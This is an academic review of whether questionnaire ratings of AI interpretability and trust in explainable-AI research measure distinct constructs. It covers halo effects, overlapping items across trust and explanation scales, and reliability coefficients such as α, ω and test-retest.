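# Do Human Ratings of AI Interpretability and Trust Measure Distinct Constructs?

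## What are interpretability, explainability and trust ratings meant to measure?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them. XAI researchers often test an explanation by showing it to people and asking how well they understand the system and how much they trust it. They treat the answers as measures of two separate attributes and then study how one affects the other. Psychologists call such attributes constructs, meaning that they can't be observed directly and must be inferred from answers or behaviour. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measurement, has methods for checking whether two sets of ratings reflect two constructs or one, but XAI researchers seldom use them. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that most studies of trust in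 AI do not report the psychometric quality of their questionnaires.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) illustrates the usual procedure. The researchers recruited 128 people online and showed them seven scenarios in which a model makes predictions. In one, the model judges whether a printed circuit board is faultless or defective, and a heatmap marks in yellow the region of the photograph that most influenced its judgment. Every participant saw each scenario twice, once with the picture alone and once with a written explanation of it generated by a language model. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with "I understand how the model works" and with a statement of trust in the model's prediction. The written explanations raised mean understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and mean trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis,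 which splits an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Of the 0.255-point gain in trust, 0.239 points ran through understanding.

Ratings of understanding and trust must measure different things before we can conclude that people trusted the predictions more because they understood the model better.

### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

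*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) describes explainability as what would allow humans to understand the inner logic of an AI system and the reasons behind its outputs. A few kinds of model have it by design, and researchers call these interpretable. A small decision tree is one example, since a reader can follow it from input to output without help. For other models, an explanation method approximates the model's logic, either for a single prediction (a local explanation, like the circuit-board heatmap) or for the model as a whole (a global explanation). Transparency is usually the broadest of the three terms. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach) takes it to mean that users have the information they want about what a technology is doing, how it reaches its results, and why. For example, if a smart oven shuts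 off mid-cooking, the owner should be able to tell whether it detected a fire risk, had a sensor error or misread the household's routine.

Few authors keep to these definitions. Hein and colleagues found researchers using interpretability, explainability, intelligibility, understandability and transparency partly as synonyms, with some equating transparency and explainability and others separating them. Some authors call a system transparent if it provides information about its decision process, regardless of who uses it, while others hold that transparency exists only in a user's experience. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Under this scheme, interpretability is part of trustworthiness by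 definition.

For questionnaires, the important distinction is between perceived interpretability and demonstrated understanding. Perceived interpretability here means the feeling of understanding that a participant reports by ticking "I understand how the model works". The term applies whichever of the five words the questionnaire uses. Demonstrated understanding is what the participant can show, for instance by predicting the verdict on a photograph of a new board or saying which region the heatmap will mark. Hein and colleagues observe that users may feel no lack of transparency even when they do not understand what a technology is doing. Truss and colleagues measured only the feeling, and they accept that their written explanations may have produced an "illusion" of understanding by making the model's decisions sound more credible.

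### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers on human-AI interaction most often cite a definition of trust that comes from work on industrial and aviation automation. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They placed this attitude in a general sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour when circumstances allow. Reliance, the act of using a system's output, is the behaviour at the end of this sequence. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

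People can also report less trust in AI than their behaviour suggests. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, studied trust between people at work and defined it a little differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party. That is closer to an intention than to an attitude. More important for measurement, they separated trust from the judgements it is based on. People judge another party's ability (its skills in the domain at hand), benevolence (whether it wants to do good to the person trusting it) and integrity (whether it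 keeps to principles that person accepts). These judgements make up perceived trustworthiness, and Mayer and colleagues write that they "are not trust per se". Each can vary without the others. A junior employee may think a potential mentor is expert and principled but still not confide a mistake, because the mentor has no particular attachment to them. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, so two users who judge a system equally capable may trust it to different degrees.

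Lee and See applied the scheme to machines. They match ability to performance, which is what the automation does and how reliably; integrity to process, which is how it works; and benevolence to purpose, which is why its designers built it.

It is less clear whether questionnaires can separate trust from perceived trustworthiness. Everett and colleagues maintain that the two concepts differ, but concede that many scales ask both whether people trust a system and whether it is reliable, and that separating expectations about a system from trust in it is difficult and perhaps not even desirable. Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust an AI at all, since trust presupposes good will or a sense of obligation in the trusted party. On their view, people who report trusting an AI are only reporting that they rely on it. Everett and colleagues answer that people still treat AI systems as things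 one can trust, which makes the attitude worth measuring, though it does not settle what each respondent means by "trust".

### Why understanding and trust should come apart

In Lee and See's scheme, understanding affects trust through process. They write that an operator will tend to trust automation whose algorithms "can be understood and seem capable of achieving the operator's goals". Understanding meets only the first of these two conditions. If an explanation revealed that the circuit-board model was responding to the lighting in the photograph, the inspector would understand the model better but have good reason to trust it less.

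Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from predictability, although other writers had tended to equate the two. A superior who always "shoots the messenger" is perfectly predictable, and subordinates withhold bad news because they know what will happen if they deliver it. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that in XAI, distrust is warranted when a system is untrustworthy, and a good explanation of such a system should increase distrust.

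Trust without understanding is at least as common. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

Perceived interpretability and trust can still be related. Lee and See argue that people draw inferences from one ground of trust to another. They use a machine's good performance to infer something about how it works, and their knowledge of how it works to predict its performance. Across a mixed set of systems, we would therefore expect perceived interpretability and trust to correlate positively, although many people would be high on one and low on the other.

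Some definitions of trust make understanding essential, rather than one of several grounds for trust. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) discuss two definitions of trust in automation that begin with an accurate mental model, one that lets the operator understand and predict the system. If trust by definition requires such a model, an operator cannot have high trust with poor understanding, and a good questionnaire should produce a strong correlation between the two ratings.

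Ferrario and Loi come close to the opposite position. They treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, and say that explainability fosters trust only if it helps justify a belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief leads people to monitor it less. They argue that explainability does not contribute to a physician's trust in a diagnostic AI, but may contribute to the public's trust in physician and AI as a pair, since patients can trust a physician who does not completely trust the AI. Most researchers who report interpretability and trust scores separately presuppose Lee and See's position, that understanding can support trust without being part of it. This position also fits the evidence better than a definitional link would, because Everett and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether interpretability raises trust.

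### From answers to constructs

A questionnaire consists of items, single statements or questions that people usually answer on a 5- or 7-point agreement scale. To get from answers to a construct, psychometricians assume a measurement model. In its simplest form, for one person's answer to one item, it is

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer and η is the person's level of the construct. The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose level is zero, which by convention is the average. The loading λ is the number of scale points by which the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit. The error ε is everything else that affected this answer, such as a misread word, a slip of the mouse or a passing mood. If an item has τ = 3.6 and λ = 0.8, and η is measured in standard deviations, a person one standard deviation above average has an expected answer of 4.4. If they tick 5, the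 error is 0.6. Researchers observe only x and have to estimate the rest from the pattern of many people's answers to several items. The claim that η is "trust" is a hypothesis they start with.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random measurement error. Averaging over more items raises it because the errors tend to cancel, which is the main argument against measuring trust with one question. High reliability shows that the scores are consistent, but not which construct they reflect.

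Two measures have discriminant validity when their correlation, corrected for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring different constructs. The correction matters because error weakens correlations. Two ratings of the same construct, each with a reliability of 0.7, will correlate at only about 0.7, and the shortfall from 1 could be mistaken for evidence of two constructs.

Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a construct have the same expected answers, whatever group they belong to. In the equation, τ and λ must be equal across groups. An engineer may have a stricter standard than a layperson for agreeing with "I understand how the model works", and so score lower despite having the same feeling of understanding. Comparing the two groups' averages would then mix a difference in the construct with a difference in how people use the scale. Everett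 and colleagues give a possible lack of invariance as one reason for caution about international surveys of trust in AI.

### The circularity problem

Suppose that ratings of perceived interpretability and trust reflect a single construct, a general liking of the system that people express whatever question they are asked. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Let λᵤ and λₜ be the loadings of the understanding and trust items on liking, and suppose a written explanation raises liking by an average of δ. The understanding rating then rises by an average of λᵤδ and the trust rating by λₜδ. People whose liking rose most will show the largest gains on both items, so the gain in one will predict the gain in the other. In a simple mediation analysis with independent errors, the share of the trust gain that appears to be mediated by understanding will equal the reliability of the change in the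 understanding rating. If that reliability is 0.8, understanding will appear to mediate 80% of the effect, although in this case it mediates none of it, because both ratings measure the same variable.

In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, a reliability of 0.8 would leave an apparent direct effect of about 0.05 points on trust. They estimated 0.016, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.104. This result is consistent both with general liking and with understanding producing trust. Truss and colleagues warn that they measured understanding without manipulating it, so the analysis cannot establish a causal mechanism. The possibility of general liking raises the more basic question of whether the understanding and trust ratings measured two separate variables.

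Some details of the experiment suggest that both ratings reflect a single liking. The understanding item was about the model and the trust item was about a prediction, yet the average ratings of the seven scenarios on the two items correlate at about 0.98, calculated from the published means (averaging over many people does inflate correlations). The written explanation of the circuit-board heatmap also included the fact that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason for trust that has little to do with how the model works. If the trust item had picked up such reasons separately, there should have been some direct effect on trust, but there was almost none. However, the gain in trust was larger among more educated participants, while the gain in understanding did not vary detectably with education, which would be unexpected if both items measured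 a single liking. Truss and colleagues treat the education analysis as exploratory and advise caution.

Other data raise the same concern. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare two kinds of explanation for a fake-review detector. They suspected halo effects because ratings of understandability, satisfaction, trust and decision support overlapped so strongly.

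Some trust questionnaires include a subscale on understandability or transparency. A researcher who correlates the total score with a rating of understanding is then partly correlating understanding with itself.

A popular finding is that people put more trust in systems they find understandable. If both ratings express liking, that shared liking accounts for part of the finding. A designer who acts on the finding may then polish the explanation and raise both scores without improving anyone's understanding of the model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an experiment on this danger. The experiment varied the amount of "trust junk" in explanations of a biased model to see whether it could persuade people that the model was fair and useful.

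## Which questionnaires are used, and what do their items ask?

The most common trust questionnaire in AI research, the Trust between People and Automation scale (TPA), is older than the systems researchers now apply it to. Jian, Bisantz and Drury worked on it in 1996 and 1997, according to their technical report *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and published it in 2000. They collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, clustered the words statistically and wrote 12 statements to match the clusters. Participants judged the words, but the experts who assessed the TPA for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, say it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. They add that the original paper never defines trust, and find that the TPA meets six of their 13 criteria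 for sound development.

Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale, also from 2000, has 25 statements about a computer that advises people on decisions. *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, the appendix to a survey of trust research, lists them all. Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) has 19 statements and meets eight of the 13 criteria, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* entry.

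XAI researchers often use two questionnaires from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018): the Trust Scale for the AI Context (TAI) and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale (ESS). The TAI's eight items, listed in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), are largely compiled from other scales. For example, "I am wary of the system" is also in the TPA, and "I like using the system for decision making" is also in Madsen and Gregor's scale. The Situational Trust Scale (STS) more narrowly measures respondents' trust in an AI in the situation they have just seen.

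The table below lists three other questionnaires on explanations. The System Causability Scale adapts a well-known usability questionnaire and has been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine. The Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale draws on research into situation awareness, which is how well operators perceive, understand and anticipate what is happening around them. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire for rating a whole series of explanations, such as a conversation in which a rejected loan applicant asks several questions.

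| Questionnaire | Origin | Items | Subscales | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | | | | |
| TPA | Jian, Bisantz and Drury, for automation | 12 | None in the original; five items are negative | "The system is dependable" |
| Human-Computer Trust scale | Madsen and Gregor, for decision aids | 25 | Perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, personal attachment | "The system performs reliably" |
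| Trust in Automation | Körber, for automation | 19 | Reliability/competence, understanding/predictability, familiarity, intention of developers, propensity to trust, trust in automation | "I can rely on the system" |
| TAI | Hoffman and colleagues, from earlier trust scales | 8 | None | "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user" |
| STS | Generalised from a six-item scale for automated driving | 8 | None | "I trust the automation in this situation" (driving version) |
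| **Interpretability** | | | | |
| ESS | Hoffman and colleagues, for single explanations | 8 | None | "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail" |
| System Causability Scale | Adapted from the System Usability Scale | 10 | None | "I understood the explanations within the context of my work" |
| SIPA | Research on situation awareness | 6 | Transparency, understandability, predictability | Agreement that the system's processing was predictable |
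| XEQ | Wijekoon and colleagues, for series of explanations | 18 | Learning, utility, fulfilment, engagement | "The experience provided answers to all of my explanation needs" |

### Understanding items in trust questionnaires

Madsen and Gregor defined trust as the extent to which a user is confident in a decision aid's advice and willing to act on it. But one of their five subscales is perceived understandability, with items such as "It is easy to follow what the system does". A loan officer could agree with every item in that subscale and still refuse to act on the system's advice, perhaps because she understands its reasoning and can see that it ignores the applicant's recent income.

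Körber's understanding/predictability subscale has four items. Two of them, "I was able to understand why things happened" and "The system state was always clear to me", could appear in any questionnaire on explanations. The other two are about whether the system's next action is hard to foresee. The TAI has one item of this kind, "The outputs of the system are very predictable", which has the same weight in the trust score as the item on being confident in the system.

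The TPA overlaps least with interpretability. Its closest item is "I am familiar with the system", and a good explanation might well raise ratings on it. Another item describes the system as behaving in an "underhanded (concealed) manner", and some respondents may agree with it simply because they can't see how the system works.

Including items about understanding is reasonable if the aim is to describe how much trust an operator has and where it comes from. Lee and See, as cited by Scharowski and colleagues, count the way a machine works among the grounds of trust, so a questionnaire that covers all the grounds should cover understanding too. But the total score can't be used to test whether understanding raises trust, because it already includes understanding.

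We can work out how large the built-in correlation might be for Madsen and Gregor's scale. If each of the five subscale scores has a variance of 1, understandability is unrelated to the other four, and those four correlate with one another at 0.5, then the sum of the four has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, and the total has a variance of 11. The covariance of understandability with the total is 1, its covariance with itself. Understandability therefore correlates with the total at 1/√11, or about 0.30, even though we assumed it was unrelated to the other subscales. A separate rating of understanding that correlated with the subscale at 0.8, and with none of the other four, would correlate with "trust" at about 0.24.

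Removing the understanding items before computing the total solves this problem and is easy with questionnaires that have subscales, but researchers do not always do it. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people use three kinds of explanation in a machine-learning tool that requires no programming. They measured trust with four of Körber's subscales, including one they call predictability, and reported improved "perceived predictability and confidence" as a finding about trust. Every participant received all three kinds of explanation, so the study had no comparison group without explanations. Even with such a group, a gain in predictability could equally have been a gain in perceived interpretability.

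### Trust items in explanation questionnaires

Interpretability questionnaires can also include items about trust. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, which is the same as perceived interpretability. But their list of the attributes of a good explanation also includes accuracy and trustworthiness, and they wrote items for those. The last ESS item is about whether the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool.

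Read literally, this item measures whether respondents feel able to match their trust to the system's quality, not whether their trust is high. Someone who learns from an explanation that a model is worthless can strongly agree with the item, because they now know never to trust the model. Respondents may not read it so carefully, and researchers sometimes don't either. Abarca and colleagues list "trust" as one of the eight dimensions of the ESS and report that novices rated the explanations as trustworthy. Their study therefore counted a rating of predictability as trust and a rating that mentions trust as satisfaction with explanations.

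Hoffman and colleagues' method for choosing items could not have detected this overlap. They gave nine draft items to 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each person rated every item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary for measuring explanation satisfaction. The researchers kept items that more than half of the raters considered essential or useful, and dropped only an item about irrelevant details, which many raters found confusing. A rater could mark an item as useful without considering whether it would be just as useful in a trust questionnaire. To check for overlap, researchers would have to show raters the definitions of both constructs and ask them to assign each item to one.

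The XEQ's overlap with trust scales is documented, because Wijekoon and colleagues put all eight items of Hoffman's trust scale into the pool from which they developed it. The pool also included the eight ESS items, seven from a checklist for good explanations, the ten items of the System Causability Scale and seven new ones on interaction. Removing duplicates and merging similar items left 32, which 13 XAI experts rated for relevance. Twelve of the 13 considered "The experience helped me build trust in the AI system" relevant to the quality of an explanation experience, and it is now one of the XEQ's learning items. All 13 rated "I am confident about using the AI system" as relevant, and it differs by only a few words from the TPA's "I am confident in the system".

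The following items could appear in either kind of questionnaire without looking out of place.

| Item | Questionnaire | Counts towards | Could also count towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know what will happen the next time I use the system" (opening words) | Madsen and Gregor | Trust | Perceived interpretability |
| "I was able to understand why things happened" | Körber | Trust | Perceived interpretability |
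| "The outputs of the system are very predictable" | TAI | Trust | Perceived interpretability |
| "I am familiar with the system" | TPA | Trust | Perceived interpretability |
| Explanation shows how accurate the tool is | ESS | Satisfaction with explanations | Perceived trustworthiness |
| "The experience helped me understand the reliability of the AI system" | XEQ | Quality of explanations | Perceived trustworthiness |
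| "I am confident about using the AI system" | XEQ | Quality of explanations | Trust |

If a written explanation includes accuracy figures, as the one for the circuit-board heatmap did, respondents may rate the explanation higher on the ESS accuracy item and also trust the model more.

### Jingle and jangle

Overlapping questionnaires can lead to two mistakes that psychologists have named. The jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. The jangle fallacy, a term Truman Kelley added in 1927, is assuming that two measures capture different things because their names differ.

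"Trust" is a clear case of jingle. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people answered both the TPA and a version of Madsen and Gregor's scale that other researchers had adapted to Lee and See's framework. It found that the two scales measured distinct constructs. If one experiment finds that explanations raise trust on the TPA and another finds no effect on the adapted scale, the results need not conflict, because they may concern different attitudes.

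Vereschak et al. (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared 21 trust questionnaires with the usual definitions of trust. Eight concentrated on positive expectations and another eight on vulnerability. One item about an automated weapons detector (AWD), "I believe the AWD is a competent performer", expresses an expectation and involves no risk to the respondent. In a questionnaire on driverless vehicles, pedestrians instead rate how comfortable they would be if their child crossed the road in front of one. A person might well think the vehicle is competent and still be uncomfortable with their child crossing.

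Predictability is a good example of jangle. A person's belief that they can predict what the machine will do counts as understandability in Madsen and Gregor's scale, as trust in the TAI, and as awareness of information processing in SIPA. A researcher who gave people both the TAI and SIPA and found that "awareness" predicts "trust" would have asked about predictability twice. In a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) describe this proliferation of constructs and questionnaires as a significant obstacle to measuring trust in automation, and they build a single model from the better-validated questionnaires.

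However, similar wording doesn't prove that two items measure the same thing. "The outputs of the system are very predictable" is about the system, while "I know what will happen the next time I use the system" is partly about the person answering. Most people can predict what a lift will do but could not explain how it works. Similar items give us a reason to suspect a single construct, but we have to test that on people's answers.

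### How researchers use the questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Ueno, Sawa et al., 2022, cited in Scharowski et al.) estimates that 89% of publications use them. Vereschak et al. reviewed 83 papers on AI-assisted decisions. Of the 66 papers with quantitative measures, 56 used a questionnaire. In 24 of those, the questionnaire was a single question, such as how much the participant trusted an algorithm's predictions, and in the other 32 it had several items.

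Those 32 papers used 21 questionnaires, most often the TPA, which appeared in 11 papers. Home-made questionnaires were fairly common, although they are not always clearly distinct from borrowed ones. One team introduced its own questionnaire, three papers merged several existing ones, and six questionnaires had no stated source. Only 14 papers reported any psychometric statistics. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of studies on human-robot trust, found that only 20.6% of them used validated tools.

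Many researchers also change the questionnaires they borrow. Vereschak et al. found modifications in 19 of the 32 papers. Eight papers had dropped items, and four had changed words, such as replacing "system" with "decision aid". Eight did not report what they had changed, and none had checked whether the modified questionnaire still worked. The TPA has been altered often enough to have its own review, the *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which notes that changing the components of a validated questionnaire can easily invalidate it.

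The most common change to the TPA in AI research is replacing "system" with "AI". Scharowski and colleagues made this change throughout the scale before testing it, so their results apply to the reworded version. They cite evidence that the term used for a technology affects how people evaluate it. In XAI experiments, the change can also affect what participants are rating, because "the system" can include the screen that displays the explanation, while "the AI" may mean only the model behind it. A participant who found the explanation helpful but the predictions poor could then respond differently to "the system is dependable" and "the AI is dependable".

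Rewording can also shift scores directly. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reversed three of the TAI's items to counter some people's tendency to agree with everything. For example, "The outputs of the system are very predictable" became "very unpredictable". The two statements are not exact opposites, so someone who finds the outputs moderately predictable might choose 3 out of 7 for both. The original item would give that person a trust score of 3, while the reversed item, once recoded, would give 5.

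Unaltered questionnaires can also be flawed. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* counted at least 100 reports that used the TPA unaltered, and found in an experiment that the original version skews towards positive ratings. If that bias is the same in every condition, comparisons between conditions can still be valid, but an average above the midpoint is not enough to show that people trust the system.

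More recent studies have not settled on a common questionnaire. In the thesis *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, Akyurt (2026) reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to 2026 and sorted their 263 trust items into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. The scheme has no category for understanding, so a coder would have to put Körber's understanding items in one of the other categories, and the results would not show the overlap between trust and understanding.

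### Do the items suit chatbots and agents?

The older items suit machines that do one job in the same way each time. One of Madsen and Gregor's reliability items is "The system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times". Most chatbots choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A user who knows this should disagree with the item, and will get a lower trust score for that accurate answer. The TAI has similar problems. An agent that works on a programming task for several hours is not "efficient in that it works very quickly", and nobody with a realistic view of chatbots would agree that they can count on one "to be correct all the time".

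A general-purpose chatbot also makes it hard to know what respondents are rating. If someone trusts it completely to proofread a letter but not at all to find legal precedents, it's unclear how they should answer "The system is reliable". One solution is to ask about tasks separately. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) asked university students to rate their trust in ChatGPT for summarising, coding, proofreading and generating ideas. Another solution is to tie each rating to a situation, as the STS does.

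Some of the old items fit better now than they did in 2000. "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs" was an odd item for most industrial controllers, but it makes sense for a chatbot that sells products or an agent with access to someone's email. The TPA, Madsen and Gregor's scale, Körber's questionnaire and the TAI still lack an item that agents need, on whether the system follows its instructions. Schaefer's questionnaire on trust in robots (2013) has two, "Follow directions" and "Perform exactly as instructed", as well as an item on keeping classified information secure. Researchers who study agents may find more useful material there than in the scales they usually borrow.

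In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), researchers pooled 63 items from existing questionnaires, including the TPA, the TAI and scales for trust in robots and in other people. They then held 12 interviews and two focus groups about generative AI and wrote new items from what people said. Most of the new items duplicated ones already in the pool, and only nine did not. This suggests that the existing questionnaires, taken together, cover most of what users mean by trust in a chatbot. The comparison does not show whether people interpret the old items as they did when the items were about fixed machines, because the researchers compared the items' content and had adapted their wording.

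Newer trust questionnaires for chatbots still overlap with interpretability. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* includes transparency and predictability as dimensions of trust. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists Rafikova and Voronin's 2026 measure of trust in a chatbot, which has eight dimensions. Five of them (understandability, competence, reliability, attachment and faith) correspond to Madsen and Gregor's subscales from 2000.

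## How reliable are the scores?

Before we can ask whether two questionnaires measure the same construct, we need to know how much of each score is random error. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that isn't error. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) describe it as the correlation we would get if the same people answered two equivalent versions of a questionnaire. Researchers rarely have two equivalent versions, so they usually estimate reliability from how consistently people answer the items on a single questionnaire.

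### Coefficients α and ω

The usual estimate is coefficient α, often called Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire with k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × C/V

Here V is the variance of the total score, and C is the sum of the covariances between different items, counting each pair twice. Random errors in different items are unrelated, so they add to V but not to C, and α falls as the errors grow. If all the items vary equally, the formula reduces to

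α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where r̄ is the average correlation between two items. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high α even if its items are only loosely related. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculates that an α of 0.80 requires an average correlation of 0.57 with three items, but only 0.28 with ten.

Coefficient ω allows some items to reflect the construct more strongly than others. Researchers first fit the measurement model x = τ + λη + ε, which gives them each item's loading λ and the variance θ of its error. With η in standard deviations,

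ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σθ]

The coefficient ω is the share of the total score's variance that comes from the construct. For three items with a variance of 1 and loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, ω is 0.76 and α is 0.72.

In classical test theory, α is never higher than the true reliability, and it can be far lower. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the example of a score that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. We can measure all three precisely, so the total would hardly change if we measured again, and its reliability is close to 1. But the three barely correlate, so α is close to 0. ω comes in several forms, and *Your Coefficient Alpha Is Probably Wrong, but Which Coefficient Omega Is Right?* is a tutorial on choosing among them. *Overestimation of Internal Consistency by Coefficient Omega* describes patterns of correlations for which ω is too high.

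Both coefficients measure internal consistency, which is how well people's answers to the items agree with each other in a single sitting. The easiest way to raise it is to ask nearly the same question several times. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* (Alkhadim, 2022) analyzed three items on students' wish to outperform their classmates. Two of the items were close to paraphrases and correlated at 0.87. The three had an α of 0.899, which fell to 0.793 after Alkhadim subtracted the part of the correlations that similar wording could explain. The correction is rough because it treats a similarity index computed from web pages as a correlation. The data also came from only 37 students.

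A high α also doesn't prove that a questionnaire measures one thing. The formula uses only the average covariance between items, so very different patterns of covariances can produce the same value. Cortina cites a simulation by Green, Lissitz and Mulaik in which a ten-item test with five unrelated factors had an α of 0.81, even though a third of the correlations between items were zero.

### The TPA and its short form

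McGrath and colleagues (2025) tested the TPA on AI systems in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In the first of four studies, 270 people in the US each read a short vignette about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps choose a mobile phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app. Half read about a system that performed well and half about one that performed badly. All of them then answered the 12 TPA items and three questions on whether they would follow the system's recommendation. The second study, with another 270 people, varied the system's integrity and replaced the medical app with a flight-booking app.

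Across the two studies, good performance raised TPA trust scores by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, depending on the application, and high integrity raised them by 1.5 to 2.5. In the first study's final model, trust scores were the only significant predictor of people's intention to use the system, and the model explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions for every application. People who were more inclined to trust machines generally gave higher scores, but those more inclined to trust other people mostly did not.

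The TPA had an α of 0.94 in both studies, although an exploratory factor analysis pointed to two factors, roughly trust and distrust. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the two factors but argue that the high internal consistency suggests the items measure a similar construct. Cortina warns against this inference. With 12 items, an α of 0.94 implies an average correlation between items of about 0.57. That average could arise if every pair correlated at 0.57, or if the items fell into a group of five and a group of seven, with correlations of 0.70 within each group and 0.45 between groups. In the second case, the two groups would measure attributes that correlate at only 0.64 after correcting for measurement error.

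ω hierarchical can distinguish a scale whose items are all equally correlated from one whose items form two groups, because its numerator includes only the variance that all the items share. It would be 0.94 in the first case and about 0.75 in the second. *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* takes a value above 0.80 to mean that most of the variance has a single source.

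McGrath and colleagues also wanted a version short enough to use repeatedly during a task. They looked for the items that correlated best with the total score and with people's intention to use the system, and whose removal lowered α most. The result is the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS):

- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

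The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable a questionnaire becomes when we change its length. If ρ is its present reliability and m is the new length divided by the old,

ρ* = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Cutting 12 items to three (m = 0.25) lowers the predicted reliability from ρ = 0.94 to 0.235 / 0.295, or about 0.80. But in studies of 182 and 180 people, McGrath and colleagues report an α of 0.97 for the short form and 0.95 for the full questionnaire, so the short form appears to be more reliable.

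The formula assumes that the three remaining items are typical of the 12, but they are not. An α of 0.97 with three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them, against about 0.57 for the full TPA. McGrath and colleagues chose these items because they went together so well, and they are close to paraphrases. *Coefficient Alpha*, a study of educational tests, warns that very high values can indicate parallel items or narrow coverage of the construct. The S-TIAS has no items on integrity or distrust.

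The narrower content did little harm in these studies. The short form detected the manipulations of both integrity and performance, and it predicted intentions about as well as the full TPA did. McGrath and colleagues see this as evidence that the short form works. But we would also expect these results if people answered all three items from a general liking of the assistant, because ratings of its reliability changed when the researchers changed its fairness. The prediction of intentions is partly built in, since the researchers had selected items that predicted them. Because each participant answered only one of the two versions, these studies cannot show whether the short form would rank people in the same order as the full TPA.

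### Stability over time

Cortina explains that the appropriate reliability estimate depends on which errors concern the researcher. α is suitable for errors that come from the choice of items, but it can't detect errors that come from the day people are asked. A person in a good mood may answer every item a little more favourably, which raises α. To detect such errors, researchers have to ask the same people again on another day.

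For the XEQ, Wijekoon and colleagues kept the 18 items that more than 75% of their experts considered relevant. All 13 experts agreed on only four of these. In a trial with 238 people, the 18 items had an internal consistency (α) of 0.956. Thirty-five students rated the same course-recommendation chatbot twice, four weeks apart, and their two scores correlated at 0.756.

Wijekoon and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.861 for the retest, which is what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for the average of two sittings (2 × 0.756 / 1.756 = 0.861). The lower figure, 0.756, is therefore the relevant one for a researcher who gives people the XEQ once. With 35 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.87. Still, the gap between 0.956 and 0.756 suggests that about a fifth of the variation in XEQ scores is consistent within a sitting but gone a month later. Using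 too high a reliability to correct a correlation for measurement error makes two constructs look more distinct than they are.

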